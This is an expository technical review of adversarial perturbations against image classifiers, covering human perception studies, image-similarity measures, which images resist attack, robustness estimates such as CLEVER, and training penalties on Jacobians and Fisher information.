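Researchers have asked different questions to test whether people detect adversarial perturbations, and the question affects the result. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) describes a method that perturbs photographs of faces to stop image generators from learning a person's appearance from a few pictures. In the study, 26 volunteers viewed 30 side-by-side pairs of photographs for each perturbation size. For each pair, they chose which image was perturbed or answered that both were the same. When pixel values changed by up to 8 grey levels, they identified the perturbed image 60.8 per cent of the time.

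A perturbation of this size was probably easier to see than the score of 60.8 per cent suggests. The paper describes this as discrimination at about threshold level, which treats 50 per cent as chance, as in a forced-choice test. But the volunteers could also answer "the same", which was always wrong. Suppose they saw the change in 60.8 per cent of the pairs and chose "the same" for the rest. In a forced-choice test, they would have had to guess on the other 39.2 per cent and would have got half of those right, for a total of 80.4 per cent, which is above the usual threshold of 75 per cent. The true figure depends on how often they guessed.

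The smallest perturbations that fool ordinary classifiers are far below the limit in the face study. DeepFool's average perturbation for GoogLeNet was about a quarter of a grey level per pixel value, roughly a thirtieth of that limit. The comparison is rough because the patterns and images differ, but people are unlikely to see changes that are too small for an ordinary image file to store.

A perturbation can affect people without their noticing it. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues tested whether patterns computed to fool several networks at once push human choices in the same direction.

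In the first experiment, 38 people saw each image briefly, followed by a distracting pattern, and chose between its true class and the class the attack targeted. As a control, the researchers turned the perturbation upside down before adding it. This keeps its size and texture but breaks its alignment with the picture and removes most of its effect on networks. The aligned perturbations raised people's error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the control (95 per cent confidence interval).

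This is weak evidence on its own, because the perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 grey levels and may have covered features that people needed to recognise the object. In a version without a time limit, people still made more mistakes with the aligned perturbations (13.5 per cent compared with 8.9 per cent).

Three further experiments, with nearly 400 people in each, avoided this problem. Participants saw two perturbed copies of the same photograph for as long as they liked and chose the one that looked more like a particular class, such as a cat. In one experiment, neither copy showed a cat, but one copy had a perturbation that made networks more likely to classify it as a cat, and the other had the same perturbation flipped from left to right. In another, the second copy had a perturbation towards a third class, so people could not succeed just by picking the more damaged picture.

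In all three experiments, people favoured the same image as the networks more often than chance. Averaged over perturbations of 2 to 16 grey levels, the difference was 3 to 5 percentage points in one experiment and 5 to 7 in the other two. The effect grew with the size of the perturbation. In the talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, one of the researchers says the effect was 2 to 3 per cent for a perturbation of 2 grey levels.

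In the threshold model, choosing correctly 54 per cent of the time requires a response about 15 per cent as strong as choosing correctly 75 per cent of the time. These results can't be converted into detection thresholds because the tasks are too different: "which looks more like a cat?" is a harder question than "which is distorted?" But they show that people have some sensitivity to these directions. The attack may partly explain this, because Veerabadran and colleagues put a layer that imitates the retina's blurring in front of the networks, which discourages patterns too fine for people to see.

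Earlier studies disagreed about whether people and networks respond alike to adversarial images. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people could often guess what label a machine would give, even for images resembling television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement between people and networks was weak and varied widely across participants and images. Agreement fell to near chance when the experimenters controlled the choice of images and answers. The remaining agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour.

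Many of the images in those studies were obviously artificial, so participants could reason about how a machine might classify them. Participants have much less to reason from when they compare two nearly identical photographs, so the results of Veerabadran and colleagues are better evidence of a sensitivity shared by people and machines. The effect is small, however, and people still recognise the original object easily.

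### Computed measures of visibility

Human experiments are slow, so most papers on attacks report a computed measure of visibility instead. Near the original image, a smooth measure is effectively an estimate of $H$. The $\ell_2$ norm estimates $H$ as the identity matrix, which is inconsistent with the thresholds that Berardino and colleagues measured.

SSIM makes a more realistic guess. Take a small window in which the image has variance $\sigma^2$, and add a perturbation with variance $s^2$ that is uncorrelated with the image and leaves the average brightness unchanged. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and the usual constants, the formula for SSIM gives

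$$1-\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{s^2}{2\sigma^2+s^2+0.0009}.$$

Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 lowers SSIM to 0.90 in a flat window, but only to 0.995 in a textured window with a standard deviation of 0.1. Like the On-Off model's contrast gain control, SSIM gives less weight to changes in textured areas. But the formula gives the same result for fine and coarse noise of equal variance and doesn't include viewing distance, so noise too fine to see can lower SSIM as much as noise that is easy to see.

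*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 such measures with human judgements. It used six attacks that do not limit the size of the change in pixel units. Three change the colours of a photograph, and three rework it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The 346 participants rated single images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). None of the attacks produced images that came close to passing for real photographs. Images from the highest-rated attack, AdvPP, averaged −0.52, compared with 0.59 for the real photographs in the same experiment.

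For each attack, the table shows the measures with the highest and lowest rank correlations with human ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean that sorting the images by the measure gives the same order as sorting them by human ratings. The number of ratings per image is an average calculated from the number of participants, each of whom rated 50 modified images.

| Attack | Ratings per image | Best measure | Worst measure |
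|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | 8.8 | TOPIQ, 0.459 | SSIM, 0.071 |
| cAdv | 3.4 | PieAPP, 0.169 | VIF, −0.087 |
| NCF | 1.7 | PSNR, 0.149 | WaDIQaM, 0.029 |
| DiffAttack | 2.2 | TOPIQ, 0.267 | CW-SSIM, 0.005 |
| AdvPP | 10.4 | TOPIQ, 0.097 | CW-SSIM, −0.156 |
| ACA | 2.3 | TOPIQ, 0.135 | CW-SSIM, 0.039 |

TOPIQ, a learned measure of image quality, did best overall, but its correlations were mostly below 0.3. PSNR is a logarithm of the mean squared error, so it ranks images of the same size as the $\ell_2$ norm does. PSNR was the best measure for NCF, but its correlation was only 0.149. LPIPS, a popular learned distance that compares the features a network extracts from two images, was not the best measure for any attack. SSIM was the worst measure for SemanticAdv, which shifts hue and saturation, perhaps because its designers meant it to compare patterns of brightness.

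Fazlija and colleagues conclude that none of the measures is a reliable substitute for human judgement. Noise in the ratings may explain some of the low correlations, since most NCF images had only one or two ratings. But it can't explain the result for AdvPP, where no measure's correlation exceeded 0.1 even though each image had about ten ratings.

A bigger reservation is that all 15 measures compare a modified image with the original, while the participants judged each image on its own. Repainting a blue car red is a large change, but the red car may look natural. A measure could therefore be good at predicting whether people would notice a difference between two images and still do badly in this study. The study is strong evidence against using these measures to claim that a recoloured or regenerated image looks real, but much weaker evidence about the small perturbations that most of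 the spectral theory describes.

Modified images that fooled more networks were not noticeably more or less convincing to people. Fazlija and colleagues tested every modified image on four other classifiers and compared the number of classifiers it fooled with its human rating. The rank correlations ranged from −0.16 to 0.08.

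## Which inputs resist attack?

When researchers say that an image resists attack, they can mean one of three things. They may mean that the smallest perturbation that changes the network's decision is large. They may mean that a particular attack failed, though a better one might succeed, as often happens when a network masks its gradients. Or they may mean that an attack succeeds only by changing the image visibly, in which case resistance depends on human perception as well as on the network.

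The table shows four invented images given to a network with two classes. The linear distance is the margin divided by the norm of its gradient. The last column gives the length at which a person would notice a perturbation in the attack's direction.

| Image | Margin | Gradient norm | Confidence | Linear distance | Noticeable length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 12 | 99.8% | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 99.8% | 3 | 2 |
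| C | 1.5 | 0.5 | 82% | 3 | 4 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.5 | 55% | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Neither confidence nor a small Jacobian is enough to identify a resistant image. The network is equally confident about A and B, but B needs a perturbation six times as long as A does. C and D have the same small gradient, but D is much closer to the boundary than C. The ranking also changes when the images are compared by visibility instead of perturbation length. A person would notice the perturbation of D, even though it is the shortest of the four, but would not see the much longer perturbation of C.

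### Do networks agree on which images are easy to attack?

Raina and Gales (2023), in *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, searched for the smallest successful $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of each image on four networks, using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They call an image attackable on a network if this perturbation is smaller than 0.05, and robust if it is larger than 0.39. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.39 is about 99 grey levels, which is easy to see.

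These thresholds apply to the single-step fast gradient sign method. When Raina and Gales switched to PGD, they lowered the thresholds to 0.03 and 0.10. An image that counts as robust under the single-step attack may therefore be misclassified after a fairly small perturbation that the attack missed.

Switching between the two attacks changed the ranking of images by perturbation size less than it changed the sizes themselves. On three of the networks, the rank correlation between the two attacks' perturbation sizes was between 0.84 and 0.95, and three less similar attacks had correlations of at least 0.82 with the single-step method. But these correlations compare attacks on the same network, so they don't show whether images rank similarly across networks.

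In their main experiment, Raina and Gales tried to predict which images would be attackable or robust on a network not used to train their detector. They trained small classifiers on the internal features of three networks (a VGG, a ResNeXt and a DenseNet), averaged the classifiers' predictions, and tested them on a Wide ResNet. They also tried predicting from the Wide ResNet's own confidence and from the average confidence of the other three networks.

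The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged images that belong to the group) with recall (the share of the group that the method flags). A perfect score is 1.

| Images to find | Dataset | Wide ResNet's confidence | Other networks' confidence | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackable on all four | CIFAR-10 | 0.660 | 0.643 | 0.682 |
| Attackable on all four | CIFAR-100 | 0.792 | 0.827 | 0.831 |
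| Robust on all four | CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.090 | 0.251 |
| Robust on all four | CIFAR-100 | 0.026 | 0.074 | 0.565 |

The detector was only slightly better at finding attackable images but much better at finding robust ones. Raina and Gales conclude that uncertainty is a poor proxy for distance to the decision boundary, which fits the invented images above. However, the detector did worse than the Wide ResNet's confidence at finding CIFAR-10 images that were robust on that model, whether or not they were robust on other models (0.435 against 0.501).

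The F1 scores also contain some evidence about agreement between networks. If a group makes up a share $\pi$ of the test images, flagging every image has a recall of 1 and a precision of $\pi$, so

$$F_1=\frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}.$$

Raina and Gales report each method's best F1 score over all thresholds, which can't be lower than the score from flagging every image. Two of the three methods scored only 0.006 at finding CIFAR-10 images that were attackable on the Wide ResNet but on none of the other three networks, so such images make up at most about 0.3 per cent of the test set. On CIFAR-100, the limit is about 0.9 per cent.

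Almost no images were easy to attack only on the Wide ResNet. This suggests that networks largely agree on which images are easy to attack. But if most images are easy to attack on at least one of the other networks, that alone may explain why so few are easy only on the Wide ResNet. Raina and Gales give those shares only as curves, without exact figures.

By the same calculation, at most about 1.5 per cent of CIFAR-10 images were robust on all four networks. Images that were robust on the Wide ResNet alone seem to have been more common, since the methods found them with scores of 0.25 to 0.30. The images that are hard to attack may really differ from network to network, or the single-step attack may have failed on different images for different networks.

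### Estimating the distance without an attack

To get a lower limit on the least perturbation, we can replace the gradient at the image with the steepest gradient nearby. Let $L_k$ be the largest norm that the gradient of the margin over class $k$ reaches within a distance $R$ of the image. This is a local Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the margin can change in that region. No perturbation shorter than

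$$\min\left(\min_{k\ne c}\frac{m_k}{L_k},\;R\right)$$

can change the decision.

The guarantee depends on the choice of $R$. In the earlier example of a curved boundary, the margin is 1, the slope starts at 0.1 and grows by 2 per unit of distance, and the true distance to the boundary is 0.95. With $R=5$, the steepest slope is 10.1 and the guarantee is only 0.10. With $R=0.68$, the steepest slope is about 1.46 and the guarantee is 0.68, the best this formula can give here.

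Computing a large network's steepest gradient exactly is impractical. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) estimates it with a method called CLEVER. The method samples 1,024 random points within distance $R$ of the image, keeps the largest gradient norm, and repeats this 500 times. It then fits a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper end, to the 500 maxima and uses that upper end as $L_k$. This takes more than half a million gradients for each image and rival class.

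They compared the scores with the CW attack on three ImageNet classifiers, using 100 photographs and a random target class for each. The table shows $\ell_2$ lengths.

| Network | Average attack length | Average CLEVER score | Images where the score exceeds the attack length |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.647 | 0.299 | 2% |
| MobileNet | 0.603 | 0.439 | 2% |
| Inception-v3 | 0.595 | 0.466 | 23% |

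For 23 per cent of the Inception-v3 images, the score exceeds the length of a successful attack, so it is wrong as a lower limit. Weng and colleagues point out that the excess was usually small. But the attack may also have missed shorter perturbations, in which case more of the scores are wrong than the table shows. The average scores also rank the three networks in the opposite order to the attack, although the paper describes the two as well aligned.

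The sampling may be part of the problem. Weng and colleagues sample uniformly within a distance $R=5$ of the image. In an image with 150,528 values, almost all of the volume within that distance lies near the outer surface, so nearly every sample is almost exactly 5 away from the image. Its displacement along any given direction, however, is typically about 0.013, while the attack moves about 0.6 in one direction. Samples almost never fall in the region the attack passes through, so steep gradients there could go undetected. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same sampling rarely failed on the other two networks.

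Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objects that CLEVER only estimates a bound and does not prove one. He gives the example of a network that first rounds each pixel value to one of 256 levels. The rounding hardly affects the network's decisions, but it makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, so CLEVER measures a slope of zero and rates a vulnerable network as highly robust. CLEVER's theory does not cover this network, because a step function has no Lipschitz constant. But Goodfellow shows that replacing the jumps with very short, steep ramps satisfies the theory, and the samples still miss the slope. Rounding errors inside a computer can have a similar effect without any warning to the user.

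Weng, Zhang and colleagues, who invented CLEVER, replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018). They compute gradients from logits to avoid softmax saturation. If the network includes a known rounding step, they calculate gradients as if that step left its input unchanged. On a DenseNet classifier with random target classes, rounding the pixels to 3 bits lowered the average CLEVER score from 0.356 to 0.262, so rounding no longer made the network look more robust.

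This answers the objection only for someone who knows what is masking the gradients, in this case the rounding step, and the score is still an estimate rather than a guarantee. The reply also introduces a version of the score that uses curvature, but the average changed little. For the runner-up class on a small CIFAR network, the two versions averaged 0.024 and 0.026, compared with an attack length of 0.101.

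The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) still includes CLEVER among the estimation methods. An estimate can help rank images by how hard they are to attack, even if it isn't a guarantee. Xu, Wang and Lu (*Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, 2026) found that, for one object detector, a distance estimated from margin, gradient and curvature predicted fairly well which images would take more effort to attack.

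### Where a linear classifier's error lies

A linear classifier has the same gradient at every input, so an input's resistance to attack depends only on its margin. In *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026) calculate how often an attack can change such a classifier's decision without changing the true label.

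Suppose that the true label is the sign of $w_\star^\top x$, while the classifier uses the sign of $\hat w^\top x$. A perturbation perpendicular to $w_\star$ leaves the true score unchanged. It can affect the classifier only through $\hat w_\perp$, the part of $\hat w$ that is perpendicular to $w_\star$ and therefore represents the classifier's error. The shortest such perturbation that reaches the classifier's boundary has $\ell_2$ length

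$$\frac{|\hat w^\top x|}{\|\hat w_\perp\|}.$$

This is again the margin divided by the gain, but only the mistaken part of the classifier, $\hat w_\perp$, contributes to the gain, so a classifier with $\hat w_\perp=0$ has no label-preserving attacks.

How many inputs have small margins depends on the data. If the inputs follow a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, then $\hat w^\top x$ is normal with variance $\hat w^\top\Sigma\hat w$. The probability that an input has a label-preserving attack of length at most $\epsilon$ is therefore

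$$2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\epsilon\,\|\hat w_\perp\|}{\sqrt{\hat w^\top\Sigma\hat w}}\right)-1.$$

This formula uses the spectrum of the data covariance $\Sigma$, not that of the Jacobian. The eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ measure how much the inputs vary in each direction.

An example shows why the location of the error matters. The inputs have three independent components with variances 4, 1 and 0.01, and the true label depends only on the first. Two classifiers each give the first component a weight of 1, but one also mistakenly gives a weight of 2 to the second component, and the other to the third.

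| Variance of the mistaken component | Accuracy | Inputs with a label-preserving attack of length 0.5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 28% |
| 0.01 | 97% | 38% |

The more accurate classifier is easier to attack. Ordinary inputs hardly vary along the component with variance 0.01, so a mistaken weight there rarely causes an error and may not lower test accuracy much. But an attacker can exploit that weight, because moving an input in that direction is as easy as moving it in any other.

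Vilucchio and colleagues make a similar comparison with many components, whose variances fall as $i^{-\beta}$. They place the true direction along the leading eigenvector and keep its correlation with the classifier fixed. A classifier is more vulnerable if its error lies along the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues than if it lies along those with the largest remaining ones. Raising $\beta$ at fixed total variance makes both classifiers less vulnerable, because it puts more of the variance along the true direction, which widens the margins.

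That benefit exists only if the true direction is the leading one. In the three-component example, suppose instead that the label depends on the component with variance 0.01 and the mistaken weight is on the component with variance 4. Only 20 per cent of inputs then have a label-preserving attack of length 0.5, but the classifier's accuracy is 51 per cent, barely better than guessing.

A much larger share of inputs is vulnerable to attack in high dimensions if the classifier's correlation with the truth stays fixed. With a correlation of 0.5, equal variance in every direction and inputs of typical length 1, a perturbation of length 0.1 is enough to attack 22 per cent of inputs successfully in 10 dimensions and 99 per cent in 1,000. More training data improves the correlation, but under the paper's assumptions even the best possible estimate from finite data leaves some error.

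The formula counts any change of decision, including one that corrects a mistake. It also requires the true score to stay exactly the same, not just the label, so it misses some label-preserving attacks. The larger limitation is that photographs are not normally distributed and the gradient of a deep network changes from image to image.

### What do resistant images look like?

There is little evidence about which properties make an image robust. Raina and Gales's detector uses internal features, and they do not describe the images it selects. Its score of 0.565 on CIFAR-100 suggests that robust images have something in common, but that could be their class, their contrast, the size of the object or something harder to describe. Most of what follows about these properties is theoretical.

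The clearest prediction is that high-contrast images should need larger perturbations to change the network's decision. In a ReLU network without bias terms, doubling every input value doubles every logit and leaves the decision unchanged. If a perturbation $d$ changes the decision on $x$, then $2d$ changes it on $2x$, so the smallest perturbation that changes the decision also doubles. If an input value of zero represents mid-grey, doubling the values doubles the contrast. Real networks usually have bias terms or normalisation layers, which weaken this relation.

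Even in this ideal case, the image doesn't become harder to attack unnoticed, as measured by SSIM. Doubling the contrast of both the image and the perturbation leaves SSIM almost unchanged, with the slight difference due to its small constants. The attack needs a larger perturbation in pixel units, but that perturbation looks the same relative to its surroundings.

An input far from the training data could be hard or easy to attack, depending on the direction in which it is unusual as well as how unusual it is. If a linear classifier's boundary passes through the origin, multiplying an input by ten also multiplies its distance to the boundary by ten, so an unusual input can be very resistant. But an input can move just as far from the data parallel to the boundary and remain easy to attack, because its distance to the boundary doesn't change.

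I would not predict whether a smaller object makes an image easier or harder to attack. It leaves fewer pixels to support the correct class, which might reduce the margin, but it may also shrink the gradient.

Comparisons between classes depend on how we average images. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (2026) defines an image's attackability as the reciprocal of its least perturbation, measured in the model's scores for human-readable concepts rather than in pixels, and averages this within each class. Two images with least perturbations of 0.01 and 1 have an average attackability of 50.5, while two images at 0.1 average only 10. A single image near the boundary can therefore make a whole class look vulnerable. The paper also reports medians and percentiles, which help here. It claims that linearising a nonlinear model gives a conservative lower bound on the least perturbation,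 but this is false if the boundary curves towards the input.

A direct study would use a strong attack to measure the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation for each input on several independently trained networks, then test how well class, contrast, object size and distance from the training data predict that size.

### Does resistance belong to the image or the network?

Resistance to attack depends on both the image and the network, because the smallest perturbation that succeeds depends on both. But some images may be easier to attack than others on almost every network, and some networks may be more robust than others on almost every image.

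Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, provide evidence that resistance to attack varies with both the network and the image. They searched for the smallest perturbation that changes a network's decision, using gradients from other copies of the network trained from different random starting weights. On CIFAR-10, the average $\ell_2$ length of these perturbations was 0.38 for ordinary networks and 1.61, more than four times as long, for adversarially trained ones. The reported spreads were 0.21 and 0.81. If these are standard deviations across images, resistance also varied widely between images on the same kind of network.

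They then tested whether perturbations made for one network exploit a peculiarity of that network or a pattern its copies have also learned. For each successful perturbation, they measured how far it moved the average output of four copies and divided this by the typical distance between real images of the two classes. A score near 1 means the copies respond as if the class had changed, while a score near 0 means they hardly respond. For an ordinary ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, the results depended strongly on how much the attack could change each pixel.

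| Maximum change in grey levels | Accuracy under attack | Successful perturbations scoring below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

When perturbations were limited to one grey level, most of the successful ones worked only on the network they were made for, but with a limit of eight, almost all of them also worked on separately trained copies. Whether an image resists a very small perturbation may therefore depend partly on chance in training, while larger perturbations tend to use patterns that networks repeatedly learn from the data.

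The test is limited because an image that resists a perturbation computed for one network may still be easy to attack on another network with a different perturbation. Suppose the margin gradients of two networks have a cosine of $\rho>0$. To first order, as with an attack confined to a few directions, changing the second network's decision with a perturbation in the first network's best direction requires $1/\rho$ times the length of the second network's smallest successful perturbation. If the gradients are perpendicular, a perturbation in the first network's best direction has no first-order effect on the second network's margin, even though each network may be easy to attack in its own best direction.

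Adam, Duvenaud and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples*, tested the effect of alignment. They trained eight pairs of small networks to have parallel Jacobians and eight to have perpendicular ones. The median share of attacks that transferred was about 92 per cent for the parallel pairs and 17 per cent for the perpendicular pairs. This is good evidence that transfer depends on how the two networks' gradients are aligned, but it doesn't show whether the same images resist attack on both networks. The correlation between the sizes of the smallest successful perturbations on different networks, each attacked separately, would better measure the image's own contribution.

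Less is known about individual images in vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports that large-scale adversarial training makes these models considerably more robust on average, and *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) finds that current models remain vulnerable to perturbed images. Neither result shows which images resist attack. The smallest perturbation that causes an error is also harder to define for these models, because their output has no single decision boundary. For example, if a perturbation changes a caption from "a red car" to "an orange car", whether the image resisted depends on whether we count that change as an error.

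## Can training or filtering force perturbations to be larger and more visible?

Training that penalises the margin's gradient should make the smallest adversarial perturbation larger, because the size of that perturbation is roughly the margin divided by the norm of the margin's gradient. This holds as long as the margin doesn't shrink just as fast as the gradient. A filter in front of the network is meant to have the same effect by weakening the perturbation before it reaches the network. Neither method measures whether a person would notice the larger perturbation.

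### Penalising all the singular values together

Jakubovitz and Giryes train a network in the ordinary way and then continue training with the loss

$$\text{cross-entropy}+\lambda\sqrt{\sum_i\|J(x_i)\|_F^2},$$

where the sum runs over the training images and $\|J\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm, which combines all the singular values. The two terms work on the ratio from both sides, since cross-entropy rewards large margins and the penalty rewards small gradients. With the penalty alone, the network could simply shrink all its logits.

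The table gives test accuracy and robustness, measured as the average length of DeepFool's perturbation as a fraction of the image's length. The cross-Lipschitz penalty is an earlier method that penalises differences between the logits' gradients.

| Training | MNIST accuracy | MNIST length | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% | 0.207 | 88.8% | 0.012 |
| Adversarial | 99.0% | 0.224 | 88.9% | 0.012 |
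| Cross-Lipschitz penalty | 98.6% | 0.290 | 88.9% | 0.021 |
| Jacobian penalty | 98.4% | 0.342 | 89.2% | 0.034 |
| Jacobian penalty and adversarial | 98.0% | 0.363 | 88.5% | 0.060 |

The penalty nearly tripled the length of the perturbations on CIFAR-10 without reducing accuracy. On MNIST, it reduced the Jacobian's average Frobenius norm by a factor of 4.4 at the original images and 3.4 at the attacked ones, but the perturbations became only 1.7 times as long. This is probably because the margins shrank too, or because the penalty removed some gain in directions that don't affect the decision.

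Jakubovitz and Giryes argue that their penalty is cheaper than the cross-Lipschitz one, which has a term for each of the $K(K-1)/2$ pairs of classes. But those terms collapse. If $g_k$ is the gradient of logit $k$, then

$$\sum_{i,j}\|g_i-g_j\|^2=2K\|J\|_F^2-2\Big\|\sum_kg_k\Big\|^2,$$

so both penalties need only $K$ gradients. They differ only in the part of the Jacobian that moves all the logits together. A network can remove that part without changing any probability, by subtracting the average logit from each one. The squared penalties are then proportional, so the different results in the table may come from the strength of the penalties.

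The attacks in these tests were fairly weak. Jakubovitz and Giryes used DeepFool, which gives only an upper bound on the smallest adversarial perturbation, the one-step fast gradient sign method, and an attack that changes a few pixels at a time. The Jacobian penalty did worse than a penalty on the loss gradient against the few-pixel attack on MNIST, perhaps because the Frobenius norm limits changes in $\ell_2$ length. The adversarial training they compared it with was also weak, since it left the size of DeepFool's perturbations on CIFAR-10 almost unchanged.

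Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, tested the squared Frobenius norm against stronger attacks and made it cheaper to compute. The exact norm takes a backward pass for every class, or 1,000 passes for ImageNet. They instead draw a random unit vector $u$ with one entry per class and use

$$\|J\|_F^2=K\,\mathbb{E}\,\|J^\top u\|^2.$$

This holds because the average of $uu^\top$ is the identity matrix divided by $K$. One backward pass computes $J^\top u$, and a single random vector per image gives an unbiased estimate. With ten classes, the estimate for a single image is noisiest when only one singular value is nonzero, and its standard deviation is then 122 per cent of the true value. Averaging over 100 similar images reduces this to about 12 per cent. Hoffman and colleagues found that networks trained with the estimate performed almost the same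 as those trained with the exact norm.

On MNIST, the penalty reduced the Jacobian's norm from 32.9 to 1.1 while accuracy stayed at about 99 per cent. Ordinary weight decay reduced it to 4.6. These norms depend on the scale of the logits, so resistance to attacks is better evidence. The penalised network resisted PGD and the CW attack better than networks trained with weight decay or dropout, and adding adversarial training improved resistance further. The Jacobian penalty therefore still helped against stronger attacks on MNIST, although this doesn't confirm the sizes that Jakubovitz and Giryes reported for CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, Roth and colleagues found that penalising only the largest singular value matched their adversarial training.

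The Frobenius norm also measures sensitivity to random noise. Adding independent noise with standard deviation $s$ to every pixel value produces a mean squared change in the logits of $s^2\|J\|_F^2$, to first order. Reducing this average also limits the worst case, since the largest singular value can't exceed the Frobenius norm.

### Penalising the Fisher information matrix

Shen and Zhang set out to penalise the largest eigenvalue of the FIM but ended up with a penalty that ignores the image. They write $F=J_p^\top GJ_p$, where $J_p$ is the Jacobian of the class probabilities and $G$ is a small diagonal matrix with entries $1/p_i$. To avoid computing the largest eigenvalue of $F$, they replace it with that of $G$, and then with the trace of $G$. The loss becomes

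$$\text{cross-entropy}+\mu\sum_i\frac1{p_i}.$$

This costs almost nothing to compute, because $J_p$ has dropped out and no derivative with respect to the image remains.

With two classes, the penalty can work against its purpose. The largest eigenvalue of $F$ is $p(1-p)$ times the squared norm of the margin's gradient, while the penalty is $1/(p(1-p))$. Lowering the network's confidence from 99.9 to 90 per cent reduces the penalty from about 1,001 to 11 but, if the gradient stays the same, makes the eigenvalue about 90 times larger.

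The penalty does limit the margin. With $\mu=0.01$ and two classes, the loss for a single image is lowest at a confidence of about 90 per cent, or a margin of about 2.25. The size of the smallest adversarial perturbation then depends on the gradient, which the penalty does not constrain.

Shen and Zhang report that, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, their method reduces the share of successful attacks without reducing accuracy. They acknowledge that the method resembles label smoothing, which trains a network to make less confident predictions. They also propose judging two networks by how many of the same perturbed images each one misclassifies. This comparison favours the retrained network if the attack targeted the original one, so a fair test has to compute new perturbations for the retrained network, preferably from its logits.

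Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, keep the image gradients and train on perturbations along the leading eigenvector. For each image, they compute the gradient of every class's log-probability, multiply it by the square root of that probability, and place the results in the columns of a matrix $A$. The FIM is then $AA^\top$, with a row for every pixel value, but $A^\top A$ has only a row for every class. If $A^\top Au=\lambda u$, then

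$$F(Au)=A(A^\top Au)=\lambda(Au),$$

so decomposing a 10-by-10 matrix gives the leading eigenvector for a CIFAR-10 image. The method moves each pixel value up or down by 8 grey levels, following the signs of the eigenvector's entries, and trains on the result alongside the original. This takes 10 gradients per image for CIFAR-10 and 200 for Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

The algorithm does not choose between the eigenvector and its opposite, so some of its perturbations may make an image easier to classify, but it can still improve robustness. If both signs are equally common, the first-order changes in the loss cancel and the second-order change remains. Inside one linear region of a ReLU network, the matrix of second derivatives of the cross-entropy loss is exactly $F$. A perturbation $d$ therefore adds $\tfrac12d^\top Fd$ to the loss on average, which penalises the network's sensitivity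 along that direction. However, a step of 8 grey levels per pixel value may leave the linear region.

The table compares four ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. TRADES is an established method that trains against changes in the KL divergence. The third row shows another method by Wei and colleagues, which takes repeated gradient steps to raise both the loss and the KL divergence. AutoAttack combines four strong attacks, here with perturbations limited to an $\ell_2$ norm of 0.5.

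| Training against | Clean | AutoAttack | CW | Median largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 78.9% | 62.4% | 46.2% | 0.144 |
| TRADES | 80.7% | 64.9% | 48.7% | 0.301 |
| Loss and KL steps | 81.9% | 70.2% | 60.3% | 0.113 |
| Leading eigenvector | 82.7% | 70.5% | 55.3% | 0.029 |

Training on the eigenvector clearly improved on PGD training and TRADES, but the eigenvalues don't explain the results well. The TRADES network has twice the median eigenvalue of the PGD network but resists both attacks better. The eigenvector network has a quarter of the median eigenvalue of the network in the third row, but is only slightly more accurate under AutoAttack and is 5 points less accurate under CW. Differences in confidence may again partly explain this.

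The test was also easier than the training. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 grey levels gives a perturbation of $\ell_2$ length 1.74, more than three times the limit set for AutoAttack, so these accuracies are not comparable with results at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8 grey levels.

### Penalising the layers that compute features

Developers often reuse the feature-computing layers of a trained network for another task and train a new final layer, called the readout. A penalty on the original network's logits can't account for a readout that hasn't been trained yet. In *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning*, Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024) therefore penalise only the layers before the readout.

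Suppose that the readout gives classes $c$ and $k$ the weight vectors $W_c$ and $W_k$, and that the features' largest gain near the image is $G$. Changing the decision from $c$ to $k$ then takes a perturbation of length at least

$$\frac{m_k}{\|W_c-W_k\|\,G}.$$

Rescaling the readout weights doesn't change this bound, so penalising their size does nothing for it, while reducing $G$ can help.

Computing $G$ directly would be expensive, so Yang and colleagues use the fact that a network's gain is at most the product of its layers' largest gains, for common activation functions. Their penalty is

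$$\frac\gamma2\sum_{l=1}^{L-1}\sigma_{\max}^2(W^{(l)}),$$

which adds up the squared largest singular values of all the weight matrices except the readout. It needs no image gradients, and one round of power iteration every ten training updates can be enough.

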